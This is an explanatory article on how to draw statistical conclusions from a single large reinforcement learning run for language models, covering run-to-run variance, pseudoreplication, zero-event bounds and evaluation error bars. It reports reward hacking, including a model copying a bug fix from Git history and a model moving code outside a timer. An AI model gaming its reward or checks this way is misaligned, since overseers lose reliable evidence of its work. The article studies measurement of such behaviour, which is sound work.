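# Drawing statistical conclusions from a single frontier-scale reinforcement learning run

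## What a single training run shows and what it hides

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

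The largest reinforcement learning runs cost so much that developers usually do each one only once. A *run* is one execution of a recipe, from starting weights to final weights. The *recipe* is the starting model, data, reward, algorithm and settings, all of which the developer fixes before training. Most of the interesting questions are about recipes, such as whether one algorithm beats another or whether a reward will teach the model to cheat. A single run produces thousands of measurements, but they all come from the same execution. Running the same recipe again would give somewhat different results, and the first run's log doesn't show how different.

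### The training loop

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical training loop. The study, which produced a recipe called ScaleRL, mostly used a model with 8 billion weights and a set of mathematics problems. At each step the system draws 48 problems and the model writes 16 answers to each, for a total of 768. The answers to a problem differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution and assigns a reward of +1 or −1.

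The update depends on how an answer did relative to the others for the same problem. The *advantage* of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is −0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. The algorithm rescales the advantages, then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. When all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The updated model then answers the next batch. The longest ScaleRL run, which used larger batches, went through this cycle 7,400 times.

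The developer periodically saves a *checkpoint*, the model's weights at one step, and tests it. Khatri and colleagues tested every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, again with 16 answers to each. The developer also watches other *training signals*, which are any quantities tracked during the run, such as average reward, answer length, or entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

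Large systems begin each step before the previous one finishes. In the usual ScaleRL set-up, 64 of the 80 processors only generate answers. The other 16 only compute updates, and they send new weights to the first 64 while answers are still in progress. An answer can therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

### Reward hacking

Reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can earn it without doing the intended task. In coding tasks, the checker typically runs a set of tests and rewards any change that passes them. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, describes tasks from public software projects. The model receives a copy of a project from before a programmer fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. But Git, which stores a project's history, could still hold later versions in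 that copy, and the model sometimes searched the history for the programmer's fix. Copying that fix would pass the tests without any debugging. Microsoft AI responded by deleting everything later than the starting version from each copy.

This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. Average reward rises whether the model learns to debug or to cheat, so developers have to look for hacks separately. Microsoft AI had a language model review the attempts, and people checked the ones it flagged. The hacking rate, which is the share of attempts that contain a hack, then becomes another training signal.

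Luck plausibly matters more for this signal than for ordinary test scores. The algorithm can reinforce a trick only after it appears in a sampled answer, and a rare trick may appear early in one run and late, or never, in another.

### Why the largest runs happen once

The longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The whole study took a little over 400,000, so repeating that run once would have increased the total compute by about a quarter. Khatri and colleagues repeated their recipe three times, but only in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours or less.

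Other reports give similar or much larger figures. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly released models, extended its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, or about $226,000 at the $2 an hour the report assumes for an H100 chip. Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GB300 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate answers. One day of that job uses more chip-hours than the entire ScaleRL run. Even in a small project, reinforcement learning can use far more compute than the rest of training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 2,472 with failed attempts, against 327 for all other training stages combined.

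Most of this money goes on generating answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final post-training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours, and that generating answers used 87% of the energy. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The processors that computed the updates sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for answers.

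Smaller runs are easier to repeat. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) draws on more than 240 reinforcement learning runs, three for each configuration, at about $100 per run. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for a run on one four-processor machine. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three runs at every point in its main sweeps, averaging about 100 GPU-hours per run, but only one large run to test the resulting predictions on a 14-billion-parameter model.

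Developers rarely repeat a final run, partly because of the expense and partly because they usually prefer to use the compute to try a different recipe. Morrison and colleagues found that 91–93% of the reinforcement learning compute for Olmo 3 went into development (trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings) rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. A developer with a budget like this could afford to repeat a final run. The Olmo 3 team did run its post-training stages several times, but it did so to compare settings such as the learning rate, so those runs provide little evidence of how much results vary when the recipe stays the same.

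### What changes when the same recipe runs again

A *replicate* is another run of the same recipe with fresh randomness. A new pretraining run usually starts from new random weights, but reinforcement learning replicates normally share their starting weights. The spread among them therefore leaves out variation from the earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 for three runs of a later training stage from one shared set of weights, and notes that these figures do not measure variation over the full pipeline.

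Runs from the same starting point diverge because the prompts arrive in a different order and the model samples different answers. These two differences can be enough to produce a large gap in results. In an unusual experiment, *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust an input image that steers a small model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Every run began from the same image, and only the prompt order and the sampled answers varied. Three runs on the ToolMind task ended with accuracies ranging from 68.4% to 83.2%. Similar scores can also hide quite different training outcomes. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the runs finished within three points of one another, but their final images were further from each other than from the starting image.

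In asynchronous systems, timing is another source of variation between runs. Microsoft AI reports that at its scale some of the servers that generate answers regularly crash, hang or slow down, and the system sends their unfinished requests elsewhere. It also discards any answer generated with weights more than 40 update steps out of date. A slow network link can therefore change which answers the model learns from, even if the training recipe stays the same.

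Runs can also vary because computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Real systems often keep sums in a more precise format, which shrinks the discrepancy without removing it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that the order varies because the software chooses among mathematically equivalent routines depending on the hardware, the data type and the number of requests it is handling together. The same paper notes that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, can amplify these differences, because a tiny numerical change can alter which subnetworks the model selects and therefore its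 output.

Small differences matter because they can grow during reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. In ordinary supervised training, the data are fixed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue in *IsoCompute Playbook* that small changes in what the model explores can substantially alter what it trains on next. For example, one different token may turn a right answer into a wrong one. That changes the advantage of the other 15 answers to the problem, which changes the weights used to generate every later answer.

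Fixing the *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in a run, is not enough to make the run repeatable, because the seed doesn't control which server finishes first or in what order a processor adds numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites studies in which models gave different outputs to the same prompt despite a fixed seed, single-prompt processing and a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random sampling. Engineers can suppress much of this variation, and Microsoft AI made determinism an explicit goal for its training cluster. But a perfectly deterministic system would only let a developer replay the same run exactly, without showing how much the result would differ with another seed.

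### Four parts of a score

A simple model keeps these kinds of variation apart. Let $y_{r,t}$ be the score of run $r$ at checkpoint $t$, during a stretch of training in which the signal has no trend. Then

$$y_{r,t} = \mu + b_r + w_{r,t} + e_{r,t}$$

or in words: score = recipe average + run effect + within-run fluctuation + evaluation noise.

| Part | Meaning | What reduces its influence |
|---|---|---|
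| Recipe average, $\mu$ | The level that the average over endlessly many replicates would approach | Nothing; this is the quantity to estimate |
| Run effect, $b_r$ | How far this particular run sits above or below the recipe average | More runs |
| Within-run fluctuation, $w_{r,t}$ | Movement of the model's true level from checkpoint to checkpoint | Checkpoints over a longer stretch |
| Evaluation noise, $e_{r,t}$ | Error from testing on a finite set of prompts and sampled answers | More prompts and answers |

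The variance of $b_r$ across replicates is the *between-run variance*, written $\sigma_b^2$, and its square root is the between-run standard deviation. The additive form is an approximation, since a hacking rate must lie between 0 and 1, but it works well enough when the rate is not near either limit.

People often measure one of these parts and report it as another. Testing a finished model three times measures only evaluation noise. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests models published by other groups this way, and notes that the resulting deviations do not measure training variance. Measuring the run effect takes several training runs, and the published values vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed gave two scores near 76 and one of 68.7. In reinforcement learning on code, *Correctness vs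 Efficiency* (2026) found between-run standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-weight model and under 0.5 for a 32-billion-weight one.

Now average the scores of a single run over all its checkpoints. Writing a bar for that average,

$$\bar{y}_r = \mu + b_r + \bar{w}_r + \bar{e}_r$$

Averaging over enough checkpoints, across a long enough stretch and with fresh test prompts each time, shrinks the last two terms towards zero and leaves $\mu + b_r$. The run effect $b_r$ is the same at every checkpoint, so averaging does not reduce it. A recipe average of 6 with a run effect of 0 predicts the same data as a recipe average of 9 with a run effect of −3, so no analysis of that run's data alone can distinguish them.

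Nor does the scatter of the checkpoints help. Subtract the run's mean from each score:

$$y_{r,t} - \bar{y}_r = (w_{r,t} - \bar{w}_r) + (e_{r,t} - \bar{e}_r)$$

Both $\mu$ and $b_r$ have cancelled, so how smooth a run is from checkpoint to checkpoint doesn't show whether its replicates would have settled at the same level or at widely different ones. Estimating $\sigma_b$ requires at least a second run or an outside assumption.

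### An invented run

In an example with invented figures, a developer trains a coding model in one large reinforcement learning run. The hacking rate levels off late in the run, and the developer measures it at 50 evenly spaced checkpoints from then on. The mean rate is 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points across checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints. The developer wants to know whether the training recipe keeps hacking below 8%.

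A textbook calculation makes this look easy. Dividing 1.2 by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of 0.17 points and a 95% interval from about 5.7% to 6.3%. The 8% limit is almost twelve standard errors above the mean.

The calculation has two errors. First, it treats the 50 checkpoints as independent observations, although a correlation of 0.9 means that each one largely repeats its neighbour. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, is therefore far below 50. Correcting for this widens the interval but leaves the second error, which is that the interval describes the level of this one run when the developer asked about the recipe.

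The 50 checkpoints would look the same whether the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points or 2 points. Suppose it is 0.5 points. A recipe average above 8% would then put this run more than four standard deviations below the average, which is hard to believe. If it is 2 points, a recipe with an average of 8.5% would produce a run at or below 6% about one time in ten, assuming that results across runs follow a bell curve.

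## State the claim and the repetition it needs

The developer in the invented example could use the same run to support four claims. These are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about | Version for the invented run | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The final weights hack in about 6% of attempts | Many prompts and answers from those weights; no replicates |
| The run | Hacking levelled off late in this run | A time-series analysis of the checkpoints |
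| The recipe | Another run of this recipe would also stay below 8% | An estimate of between-run variance |
| A cause | A stricter checker kept hacking below 8% | A comparison with and without the checker, or randomisation |

A *model claim* describes one set of weights. Replicates add nothing to it, because each replicate is a different model. But the developer has to test the weights that the claim describes. The 6.0% figure averages 50 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the final checkpoint could easily be at 5% or 7%. The easiest model claim to support is that a model can do something at all, because one transcript is enough to show it. For example, *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which the model had to speed up some training code. The model moved the computation into a function that the timer didn't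 cover.

A *run claim* describes how a signal changed during one run, for example that reward hacking rose after a certain step. The run's checkpoints are the right data for such a claim, provided the analysis accounts for the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints.

A *recipe claim* predicts what would happen if someone ran the recipe again. For pretraining, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, which is the particular model researchers download, from the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had reported on BERT, an early language model from Google, but most published results came from a handful of released checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 more times, each with new starting weights and a new data order. The original scored above all 25 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and below all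 25 on a reading-comprehension test. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but the original was clearly a poor guide to what their version of the procedure produces.

A method's average score can also be mistaken for the score of a single model. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving passages from old conversations, reports a headline ranking score of 0.6560, averaged over five seeds. Its developers hadn't saved those five models, so they released another one trained with the same recipe. They warn users that the headline score estimates what the method achieves and is not the measured score of the released model.

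A *causal claim* attributes the result to one feature of the recipe. The usual evidence is a set of runs with the feature and a set without it, which can require many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Its seed check took one additional training run and invalidated five conclusions already in the draft. But behaviour was almost identical across the same three seeds. All of them produced reasoning in Greek every time, in traces averaging 132 to 152 words. The number of runs a claim needs therefore depends on the outcome being measured as well as the recipe. A developer can sometimes avoid extra runs by randomising a feature within one run.

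*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for small budgets, sorts single-seed claims in much the same way. Verma accepts a measured speed-up if the measurements cover repeated batches, but rejects a two-point accuracy gain or any claim that a method is stable across runs. One of the handbook's early findings, that a compressed 4-bit number format matched 16-bit quality, rested on a single seed, and Verma retracted it after further runs.

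Verma also argues that one seed is enough when the variation inside a trial is small enough to show that seeds must agree. This is reasonable for the handbook's example, which measures how many of a fast helper's drafted tokens a model accepts, averaged over many prompts. The argument fails for the outcome of training, because the scatter inside a run doesn't show how much results differ between runs.

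### Pseudoreplication

Treating evidence about one run as evidence about a recipe is an example of what ecologists call pseudoreplication. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagines an experiment to test whether maple leaves rot at different speeds one metre and ten metres down in a lake. The experimenter puts eight net bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and measures how much the leaves have rotted after a month. A significance test on the 16 bags is legitimate, but it can only show that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. To learn about the effect of depth, the experimenter has to spread the bags over several spots at each depth.

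*Pseudoreplication* means counting many measurements of one treated unit as if they were many treated units. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 published field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

In reinforcement learning, the recipe is the treatment and the run is the treated unit. The measurements inside a run come in three layers, and each is genuine repetition for a narrower question:

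- Rollouts, or sampled attempts, show how a checkpoint does on one prompt.
- Prompts show how it does on that type of task.
- Checkpoints show how the run's level moved over time. Hurlbert calls it temporal pseudoreplication when someone counts successive dates as replicates, and considers the risk of false findings very high because successive samples from one unit are so obviously correlated.

If the developer in the invented example tested each of the 50 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts with 16 attempts each, the log would hold 800,000 scored attempts but only one training run, so the sample size for a recipe claim would still be one.

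Collecting more data inside each unit makes the error worse. Hurlbert illustrates this with a herbicide that has no effect on the beetles in a field. One half of the field happens to hold 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50. An experimenter who sprays one half and compares the two will wrongly find an effect 6% of the time with three samples per half and 16% of the time with 30. The error rate approaches 100% as the number of samples increases, because the two halves differed before the spraying.

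The same thing happens with training runs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two recipes differ only in a feature that has no effect on hacking. Both average a 6% hacking rate, with a between-run standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer runs each recipe once and samples 1,000 independent attempts per run, a standard test at the 5% level finds a "significant" difference about 24% of the time. With 100,000 attempts per run, that rises to about 88%.

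If a developer with three runs per recipe pools all the attempts and tests the totals, the replicates don't help, because the analysis discards the spread between runs. Hurlbert's simplest remedy is to reduce each unit, here a run, to its mean and compare the means.

Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Whether or not that is a fair criticism of ecology, the difficulty with a single run doesn't depend on calling it pseudoreplication.

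Hurlbert also considers unreplicated experiments reasonable when the system is a whole lake, when replication costs too much or when the expected effect is very large. He praises studies in which researchers fertilised entire lakes and convinced readers with almost no statistical tests. He objects to tests that make tentative conclusions look more rigorous than they are. Two decades later, he added that some unreplicated experiments do allow valid tests of a treatment.

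### When no run has shown the behaviour

Some recipe claims have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a run learns to hack at all. Suppose each run does so with probability $p$. The chance that $k$ independent runs all stay clean is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper bound, $p_u$, is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect.

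| Clean runs, none with hacking | 95% upper bound on the probability of hacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

One clean run rules out very little, because a recipe that leads to hacking in 90% of runs would still produce a clean run 10% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the hacking rate is below 10% takes 29 runs, all of them clean, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59.

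Doctors often use $3/n$ as the upper bound on the rate of an event not seen in $n$ patients, a shortcut that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives for more than 30 patients. With three runs it would give a useless 100%, but it works well for attempts. If the final weights produce no hacks in 3,000 independent attempts, the upper bound on that model's hacking rate is about 0.1%. With only one run, the upper bound on the probability that another run of the recipe would learn to hack is still 95%.

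The run in the invented example did hack, but the developer could define the event as the hacking rate levelling off above 8%. The one run avoided this, so the upper bound on the event's probability is again 95%. This calculation ignores how far below 8% the run's rate was, and using that distance would require the standard deviation between runs.

A positive result is slightly more informative. If the only run hacks, the recipe can produce hacking, and the 95% lower bound on its probability is 5%. Agreement across related runs strengthens the evidence. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained one tutoring model at each of several adapter sizes (an adapter is a small set of added weights) and saw the same collapse in 100% of cases at every size. It also found the collapse on 200 cases outside the training data, and argues that a lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the result.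 The agreement across sizes supports this argument, since each size was a separate run with its own random start. The 200 extra cases show only that the collapse extends to new prompts. The paper makes no claim about small differences between sizes, which it could not distinguish from chance.

The upper bound makes several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and share one recipe. A developer who fixes a flaw after the first run and then sees two clean runs has two runs of the new recipe, not three.
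- The count includes every run, even those that the developer abandoned. If people tend to stop runs that look suspicious, the remainder will look too clean.
- The runs are as long as the one in question, since a trick may appear only late in training.
- The monitor catches every run that hacks. If it catches only 80% of them, the developer has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises the figure for three runs from 63% to 79%.

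The bound also assumes that the developer knows nothing beyond the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting existing knowledge into a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose earlier projects suggest that hacking occurs in about one run in ten, and the developer expresses this as a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. The 95% upper limit on the hacking rate is then 28% before any run and 26% after one clean run, so nearly all the reassurance comes from the earlier projects. Relying on them may be sound, but readers need to see the prior to judge that.

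### A system-card claim in four versions

A system card is the testing report a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 "expresses distress slightly less often than other recent models during post-training".

As written, this is a run claim that distress appeared less often in Mythos 5.1's post-training than in that of other recent models. Counts from the training transcripts can support it if Anthropic detected distress the same way in each run. The claim doesn't imply that distress fell as Mythos 5.1's training went on. Showing that would require the rate of distress at successive steps.

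A claim about the model would be that the released Mythos 5.1 expresses distress less often than its predecessors. Training transcripts are weak evidence for this, because they come from many earlier versions of the weights. Tests of the final weights are better evidence, and Anthropic's evaluations use those weights unless it specifies otherwise. Anthropic describes the model's expressed emotion in deployment and behavioural audits as broadly similar to that of previous models, which gives the claim little support.

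The recipe version of the claim is that Mythos 5.1's recipe would again produce less distress if Anthropic repeated the post-training of all these models. The comparison has only one training history per recipe, so a slight difference could easily come from the run effect. Anthropic found that the model's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent across repeated interviews. But those interviews all sample one set of weights, so their consistency supports only a claim about the model.

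The causal version would be that some change in training made the model less prone to distress. The reported comparison can't establish this, since successive models differ in many ways. The newer model may instead show less distress because it failed less often. According to Anthropic, task failure accounts for almost all of the negative emotion that Mythos 5.1 expresses in deployment. If the same holds in training, a more capable model or easier tasks would reduce distress even if the model reacted to failure the same way. Separating these explanations would take runs with and without the change, on the same tasks.

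### When only one model ships

A developer might object that claims about the recipe have little practical value because users only deal with the one model the company ships, and that compute should go into testing that model rather than training replicates, most of which nobody would use. This is right for the decision to release. If the final weights hack in 20% of attempts, a 6% average for the recipe doesn't make them any safer to release.

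But developers also use past runs to manage future ones. Suppose the developer in the invented example sets an alarm at 8% for the next run because the last one levelled off at 6%. If the between-run standard deviation is 0.5 points, a run with an unchanged recipe would level off above the alarm about one time in 400. If it is 2 points, the chance is about one in four, and the developer would waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Both figures assume that the levels follow a bell curve and that the developer knows nothing else about the recipe average. Choosing the threshold therefore involves a recipe claim, even if nobody states it.

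Lessons for the next run also depend on recipe claims. In its 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. In an earlier risk assessment, Anthropic hoped to "further reduce the rate of concerning behavior occurring during training". Such work helps only if the behaviour would have recurred, and a clean run afterwards is weak evidence that the fix worked. If the old recipe led to hacking in half of its runs, the next run would have had a 50% chance of being clean without the fix.

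Knowing the mechanism behind a result can replace some of the repeated runs. After Microsoft AI deleted the later versions from each project's history, the model could no longer copy the programmer's fix from there, whatever the seed. But a single run without cheating would be only weak evidence that the model won't find another way to cheat.

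## Put an interval on the level of a training signal

The developer in the invented example wants to state the level at which hacking settled late in the run. An interval for that level must account for both evaluation noise and fluctuation within the run.

### Evaluation noise at one checkpoint

Suppose a developer tests one checkpoint on 1,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each, and 60% of the answers pass. The prompts vary widely in difficulty, so their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.4. The score would change a little if the model answered the same prompts again. It would also change if the developer picked 1,000 other prompts of the same kind.

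Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into these two parts. Let $p_i$ be the true pass rate on prompt $i$, and $s_i$ the average of its $K$ answers. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s_i) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}$$

The first term is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. For the second, a single pass-or-fail answer has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which averages

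$$\mathbb{E}[p_i] - \mathbb{E}[p_i^2] = 0.6 - (0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.08$$

Dividing each term by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error, the typical size of the error, for each source:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{answers}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.08}{16 \times 1000}} \approx 0.002 \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{prompts}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

Together they still come to about 0.013, which gives a 95% interval from about 57.5% to 62.5%. Almost all of the interval's width comes from the choice of prompts.

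A developer can get the total standard error without separating the two parts by averaging the 16 answers to each prompt, taking the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages and dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Here that would give a standard error of 0.004, less than a third of the correct figure.

Extra answers per prompt reduce the standard error only up to a point. It would be 0.0155 with one answer per prompt and still 0.0126 with unlimited answers. Spreading the same 16,000 answers over 16,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.004. How much extra answers help depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, they can remove up to two thirds of the variance, but here they can remove only one third.

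Related prompts make the standard error larger. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. Miller grouped the questions by passage and recalculated the standard error, which rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Coding tasks from the same software project are probably related in a similar way, so a developer with 1,000 tasks from 50 projects should group them by project when calculating the standard error.

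On a small test, noise can make almost any training curve seem to show real changes. *What Broke & Why* gives a 95% margin of about ±16 points for 36 samples at an accuracy near one half, and ±4.4 points for 500. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs whose checkpoints passed 14 to 19 items on a 19-item test. Both shipped models came from checkpoints with the top score in their run. The paper treats fluctuation between nearby checkpoints as a reason to test more of them and find the local peaks. But if every checkpoint had the same 90% chance of passing each item, about one in seven would score 19 and about one in 28 would score 14 or less. Each run contained an unbroken stretch of checkpoints at 18 or above, which is better evidence of a real peak if the stretch was long. Even then, the highest of many noisy scores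 is probably above that checkpoint's true accuracy.

### The same prompts at every checkpoint

Developers usually test every checkpoint on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easier than is typical, every score is too high. The measured score of checkpoint $t$ is then

$$\hat{y}_t = y_t + c + a_t$$

where $y_t$ is the checkpoint's true rate over all prompts of that kind, $c$ is the error from the choice of prompts and $a_t$ is the error from sampling answers. Averaging 50 checkpoints shrinks the typical answer error from 0.002 to 0.0003. The prompt error stays at 0.013, because all 50 scores share it. (In reality $c$ changes slowly as the model improves on some prompts more than others, but neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same error.)

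The developer cannot tell from the curve how large $c$ is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a plot of scores against training steps shows the noise from sampled answers but not the noise from the questions. Even a very smooth curve can therefore be well above or below the true level. The developer has to estimate the prompt error from the spread between prompts, as in the calculation above.

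Reusing prompts is a great help when the claim is about a change. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's cancels most of $c$. Suppose the two checkpoints' pass rates on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of the difference is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.16 \times (1 - 0.95)}{1000} + \frac{2 \times 0.08}{16 \times 1000}$$

which gives a standard error of about 0.005. With separate sets of prompts it would be 0.018. To get this benefit the developer has to compute the difference prompt by prompt and take the standard error of those differences.

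Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. The difference was 1.7 standard errors when the results were paired by task, and 3.5 when each task's results were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. In these paired comparisons, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from sampling answers. The result establishes a difference between the two runs on this kind of task, but not between the two recipes.

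*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) puts intervals of this kind on a single run trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. At each checkpoint the model gave 320 answers to each of 150 held-out problems. The study then drew 150 problems at random with replacement, kept all the answers to each, recomputed the score, and repeated this 2,000 times. Solution coverage, which measures how much of the range of possible solutions the model still finds, had an interval of 0.277 to 0.397 at step 50 and 0.079 to 0.145 at step 275. The intervals don't overlap, so coverage clearly dropped in that run. With 320 answers per problem, most of the remaining width comes from having only 150 problems. An interval for the drop itself would probably be narrower than these two suggest, because both checkpoints faced the same problems.

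A fixed set of prompts therefore works well for measuring change, but measuring the level requires a large set or fresh prompts at each checkpoint. There is no prompt error in the rare case where the developer cares only about those particular prompts.

### Measured evaluation spreads

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested finished models repeatedly with different sampling seeds. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did the same for checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, in four rounds. The second paper states that the resulting spread reflects only evaluation sampling, not variation across training runs. The table compares a small DeepSeek reasoning model with a later checkpoint trained from it.

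| Test | Questions | Starting model, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Trained checkpoint, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 50.8% ± 8.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5% ± 3.9 | 90.0% ± 2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.9% ± 0.3 | 91.6% ± 0.1 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between rounds of testing, in percentage points. *A Sober Look* gives a range of 5 to 15 points for these deviations in its text, but most of the deviations in its main results are smaller. The MATH-500 figures are also rough because they come from three and four rounds. Among ten related models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, the deviation on MATH-500 ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points.

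Yang and colleagues propose a way of combining two checkpoints from one run, and report that it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.83% to 54.17%. With 30 questions and four rounds, that is 65 right answers out of 120 instead of 61. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement, and they do not claim significance for individual tests. The rise in this model's accuracy on all nine mathematics tests is more persuasive.

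The spread between rounds also doesn't include the error from the choice of questions. For the starting model on AIME 2024, a pass-or-fail score with a mean of 28.7% has a total variance of about 0.205 per question. A standard deviation of 4.8 points between rounds implies that sampling accounts for only about 0.069 of that variance. The remaining 0.136 comes from differences between questions, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points on a 30-question test. Averaging ten rounds reduces the sampling error to 1.5 points but doesn't reduce the 6.7-point error from the choice of questions.

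Even the sampling error is better estimated from the spread of answers within each question than from the totals of a few rounds. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the variance estimate based on five round totals was about 500 times as variable as the one based on within-question spread.

Changes in the testing set-up can create false jumps in scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points, even after averaging over ten seeds. Sampling noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five such averages, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference. A developer who moves testing to another cluster during a run should still retest some earlier checkpoints there.

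### The mean of correlated checkpoints

Testing each checkpoint perfectly would still leave the movement of the true rate. Suppose the signal has no trend, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho_k$ between checkpoints $k$ places apart. The distance $k$ is the *lag*. The variance of the mean of $n$ checkpoints adds up the covariances of all pairs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$$

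Each checkpoint paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$, for a total of $n\sigma^2$. There are $n-k$ pairs at lag $k$, and each appears twice in the sum, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

If the checkpoints are independent, every $\rho_k$ is zero and the formula reduces to the textbook $\sigma^2/n$. Positive correlations make the bracket larger than 1. Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size.

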